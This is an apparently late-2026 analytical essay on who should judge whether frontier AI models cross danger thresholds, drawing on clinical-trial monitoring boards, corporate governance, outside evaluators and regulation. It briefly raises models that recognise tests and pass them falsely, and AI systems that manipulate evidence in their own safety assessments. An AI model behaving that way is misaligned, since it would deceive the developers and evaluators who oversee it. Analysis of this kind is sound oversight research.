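In METR's range for Mythos, the true figure could be 3.4 times the measured one. With that much uncertainty, a company can show that its model is below 160 hours only if the measured figure is below about 47. Any model measured between 47 and 160 hours would count as possibly dangerous, even if it was harmless.

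Similarly, by Bayes' rule, a company that initially puts the chance of danger at 10% must divide the odds by about 37 to get below society's 0.3% threshold. Three independent reassuring results are enough if each is four times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. But a model that recognises tests might pass all three for the same reason, in which case they would provide little more evidence than one.

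Companies have partly avoided having to prove that a model is harmless by arguing that its protections work. Google DeepMind released Deep Think without showing that it was harmless. It argued in an internal safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its protections dealt with the risks it had found. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. People can check such claims by attacking the protections. The burden of proof stays on the company, but it is much easier to show that filters work than to show what a model will never help anyone do.

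This solution works less well for a model that might act against its own developer. Anthropic's July 2026 policy says that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a safety assessment, and could manipulate the evidence. Every argument for the protections would then need a separate argument that its evidence had not been manipulated. The critics may be right that nobody will have strong proof soon for dangers like this.

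A requirement that nobody can meet also tends not to last. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it believed no single company could provide the strictest security that some dangers might require. The rule might have lasted longer if it had said what the company could still do without that security. For instance, it could have allowed the company to use a new model in isolated systems, with a limit on how many copies ran at once, while it kept working on the protections.

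Stopping one model is also a much smaller step than stopping everything. Under Anthropic's 2023 plan for a pause, customers would have kept the models they already had, which had passed earlier tests. They would have gone without the next improvement, which could be a serious loss if the new model would help doctors or scientists. This loss belongs in C, the cost of acting.

A model without proof of safety isn't necessarily dangerous, but the remaining risk may still be too high to accept. If the best available tests leave a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, the company still has to compare that 2% with its action threshold, as it would with any other estimate.

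## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed?

A company that has to pay for crossing a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. Suppose the threshold is a speed-up of 2, and five sound ways of measuring the speed-up give 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. The company can report one of the first three and carry on without lying. Lowering the threshold to 1.6 would settle this case, but the company would have the same choice the next time its results fell on both sides of the threshold. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that "if there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning."

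### How clinical trials divide the work

Drug companies have the same conflict of interest when they test a medicine they hope to sell, so in many large trials an independent monitoring board judges the results while the trial is running. Its members are usually doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. They are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome. Every few months they see how many patients in each group have died or fallen ill, a comparison that the company and the doctors treating the patients normally don't see. The board then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

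The board and the company agree on stopping rules before anyone sees results, because repeated looks at the data make a chance finding more likely. If a drug does nothing and the board looks five times, accepting a 5% risk of error each time, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect at least once. Most rules therefore require much stronger evidence at an early look.

A trial's stopping rule can be looser for harm than for benefit. In an invented trial, 1,000 patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 50 of the placebo group have died. A strict rule for benefit might stop the trial only if about 22 or fewer of the drug group had died, while a looser rule for harm might stop it if about 72 or more had. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would trigger the benefit rule about once in 2,000 looks at the data and the harm rule about once in 44.

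This difference makes sense because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a trial stops early on a lucky run of results, doctors may prescribe a useless drug to millions of people. If it stops on an unlucky run, the world loses a drug that hadn't yet shown any benefit, and the patients in the trial avoid a possible danger. An AI developer could copy this by requiring strong evidence to lift a precaution and weaker evidence to add one.

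In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. The US government paid for a trial to check. The trial's designers were so confident the drugs would help that they originally planned a statistical test that looked only for benefit. In April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, because 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

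Monitoring boards have limited formal power. The company or agency running the trial usually chooses and pays the members, and it can reject their advice, although doctors and regulators would then want to know why. Board members can also have conflicts of interest. During VIGOR, the trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, the board noticed more heart problems among patients taking Vioxx but let the trial continue. NPR reported in 2006 that the chairman's family owned about $73,000 of shares in Merck, the maker of Vioxx, though he might have made the same decision without them.

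A board for AI would have weaker evidence, since it couldn't compare deaths in two similar groups. But it could still make the company agree beforehand on which of the five measurements would count, and then interpret the result itself.

### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of profit by organizing as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. This structure protects directors who accept a loss for safety, but it doesn't specify how much evidence of danger is enough.

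The company also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has five trustees and is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). It can appoint four of the seven directors (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). It can also remove those directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The seven co-founders have the final say on most other matters because they jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. The shares sold to the public carry the rest (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*).

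Other people can overrule the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could do so, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Now, dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, so outside investors can't do it alone and any one founder can prevent it. But the trust is supposed to check the founders as well as the investors. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests.

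Anthropic's founders and employees have a great deal of money at stake. The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. NPR puts the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232bn, an average of about $44m each, though the shares are surely spread very unevenly. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

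Each founder holds more than $20bn of shares and has promised to give away 80% of them. A founder with $20bn would keep $4bn, and would lose $400m of that if the share price fell by 10%. The founder may also care about the value of the donated shares, since they fund causes he believes in. The pledge is voluntary, and it weakens the financial motive but does not remove it.

So far, the listing hasn't stopped Anthropic from slowing down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. It had already warned investors in its filing that such decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Because shareholders read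 that warning before buying their shares, directors will find an expensive pause easier to defend.

None of these arrangements requires an independent party to judge the test results. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether a model had reached a threshold. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before a launch, but didn't need either body to agree. The board now has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Like most directors, they depend heavily on what the staff tell them.

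Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back Mythos for several months, when the company felt it was ahead. The decision would be harder if the trust and the founders disagreed while a rival was catching up.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's structure gives a committee more direct power over a launch. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or stop a release. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

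Formally, this committee is closer to a trial monitoring board than Anthropic's trust is, because it can rule on a particular model. But the Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the reorganisation, a stake worth around $130bn. It plans to spend that money on charity, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave it with less to spend. Anthropic's trust has no such stake. The Foundation's board and the company's board also had mostly the same members at the time of the reorganisation.

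A board's legal power may not be enough if the staff resist. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The dispute wasn't about a test result, and many employees may simply have been loyal to Altman. But they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86bn, and the turmoil threatened that sale. Directors who blocked an important launch could face similar pressure.

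### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't describe all its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

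METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced the next day that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. These publication terms come close to what METR had asked for.

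OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic and with an earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes that earlier review.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August |
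|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Two people |
| Planned length | No published end date | Four months | Three weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort |
| Can the company redact? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |
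| Can evaluators tell readers about redactions? | Yes | Yes | No |

Apollo's terms are much better than those of the summer review, but they still leave OpenAI a lot of control. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

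Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fall short of it. They are short pilots, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR, for example, can set its own priorities but may examine only one large training run. The criticism seems fair for now. In a follow-up planned for early 2027, Transluce hopes to study how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models, which would come closer to the central question.

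METR's access at Anthropic is also unusual. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in that tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. A new evaluator may well need to prove it is competent and discreet, but this arrangement also gives it a reason to please Anthropic.

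Evaluators admit to feeling this kind of pressure. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six days there over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

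### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR reports that it raised commitments of around $71m in the six months before August 2026. It therefore doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission to do this work.

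Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients use Claude. Faculty has an obvious conflict because its parent company helps to sell the product, even though Accenture is big enough to survive without that business. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar concern. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn, though Goodfire turned the offer down.

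An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can matter a lot. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

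An industry fund could pay AI evaluators in the same way, and someone other than the developer could assign them. Their work would be harder to check, because a second inspector can measure smoke from a chimney more easily than a model's ability to deceive.

### Which laws let an outsider decide

Even an evaluator with excellent access usually can't make a company act. It can publish a finding, which may embarrass the company or alert a regulator, but someone else needs the power to enforce it.

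The European Union has gone furthest in letting an outside body decide. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and it can fine developers that refuse to comply. The Commission can therefore overrule a company's reading of the evidence before that evidence is decisive. These powers are aimed mainly at models on the European market, so they may be less useful against a model that a company uses only internally.

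Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also have to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't define the "appropriate" access that evaluators should get. They found that evaluators often have limited access, information and time.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The bill New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

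| Rule | Main requirement | Can an outsider block or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, the Commission can |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No |
| White House accord | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | No, it is voluntary |

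A ban on false statements wouldn't help much with a case like Anthropic's August report, which was accurate but didn't reveal how close the company was to its threshold.

Courts can also question a company's judgement, but usually after harm has occurred. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A ruling against OpenAI could make other companies more careful, but it will come too late to affect what OpenAI did in June.

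The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. The one-page document doesn't say how the evaluations should work. Trump called it "morally binding". It has had some effect, because both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators, but the companies still choose who examines them.

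A federal law could change this, and the burden of proof it sets would be important. Critics say a draft bill Anthropic gave to Congress would set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model, and would override significant parts of state law. thezvi reports that Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including his public argument in June that the government should have the power to block releases. Both accounts can be true, because a government may have the power to block a model but need so much proof that it can never use that power.

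### The case against outsiders

An outside evaluator may be less biased than the company but also know less. In an invented example, the threshold is again a speed-up of 2. The company's estimates have a typical random error of 5%, and wishful thinking makes them 15% too low on average. The outside evaluator's estimates don't have this bias, but their typical random error is 10%. If the true speed-up is 2.2, the company has a 12% chance of concluding that the threshold has been crossed, while the outside evaluator has an 82% chance.

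If the company's bias is only 5%, its chance rises to 79%, almost the same as the outsider's. It also hardly ever raises a false alarm when the true figure is 1.8, while the outsider does so about 13% of the time. Replacing the company's judgement therefore makes sense only if the bias is large compared with what the outsider doesn't know.

Tallarita, who worries about Anthropic's insiders, also told NPR that he doesn't think the government "knows enough to regulate AI". But outsiders can sometimes find things a company has missed. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

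Outside reviews also take time. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report 83 days after the report. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 60% in that time. Permanent access should shorten this delay, but reviews also need enough people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rely on decades of established procedure.

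The companies' worries about secrecy have some basis, because every evaluator with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information.

Regulators can grow too close to the companies they supervise. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. AI regulators would face similar pressure to rely on developers' staff, or to hire people who hope to work for a developer later.

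Officials also have their own reasons to act too early or too late. Regulators have a motive to be too cautious, because everyone can see the mistake when they approve a product that kills people, but few of the people who would have benefited from a useful product find out that it was delayed. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has the opposite motive. It may also want things unrelated to safety. In February 2026, talks between Anthropic and the US government broke down over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. An official with the power to block a release could use it to win that kind of dispute.

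These objections are strongest against letting an outsider cancel a product, and much weaker against letting one start a temporary precaution. A company could agree to begin precautions if either its own staff or the evaluator concludes that it has crossed the threshold. With a 5% bias and independent errors, at least one of them would notice a true speed-up of 2.2 about 96% of the time. If both had to agree, that would fall to about 65%. The real benefit would be smaller, because both would rely on many of the same tests and their errors wouldn't be fully independent. Letting either side trigger action also causes more false alarms, so it suits inexpensive, reversible steps such as closer monitoring or a short delay.

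The evaluator would still need a rule for uncertain estimates. Most of METR's researchers leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed its threshold by July, so an agreement based on METR's best guess would have changed nothing. If the agreement had instead required precautions unless METR could rule out a crossing, Anthropic would have had to start them.
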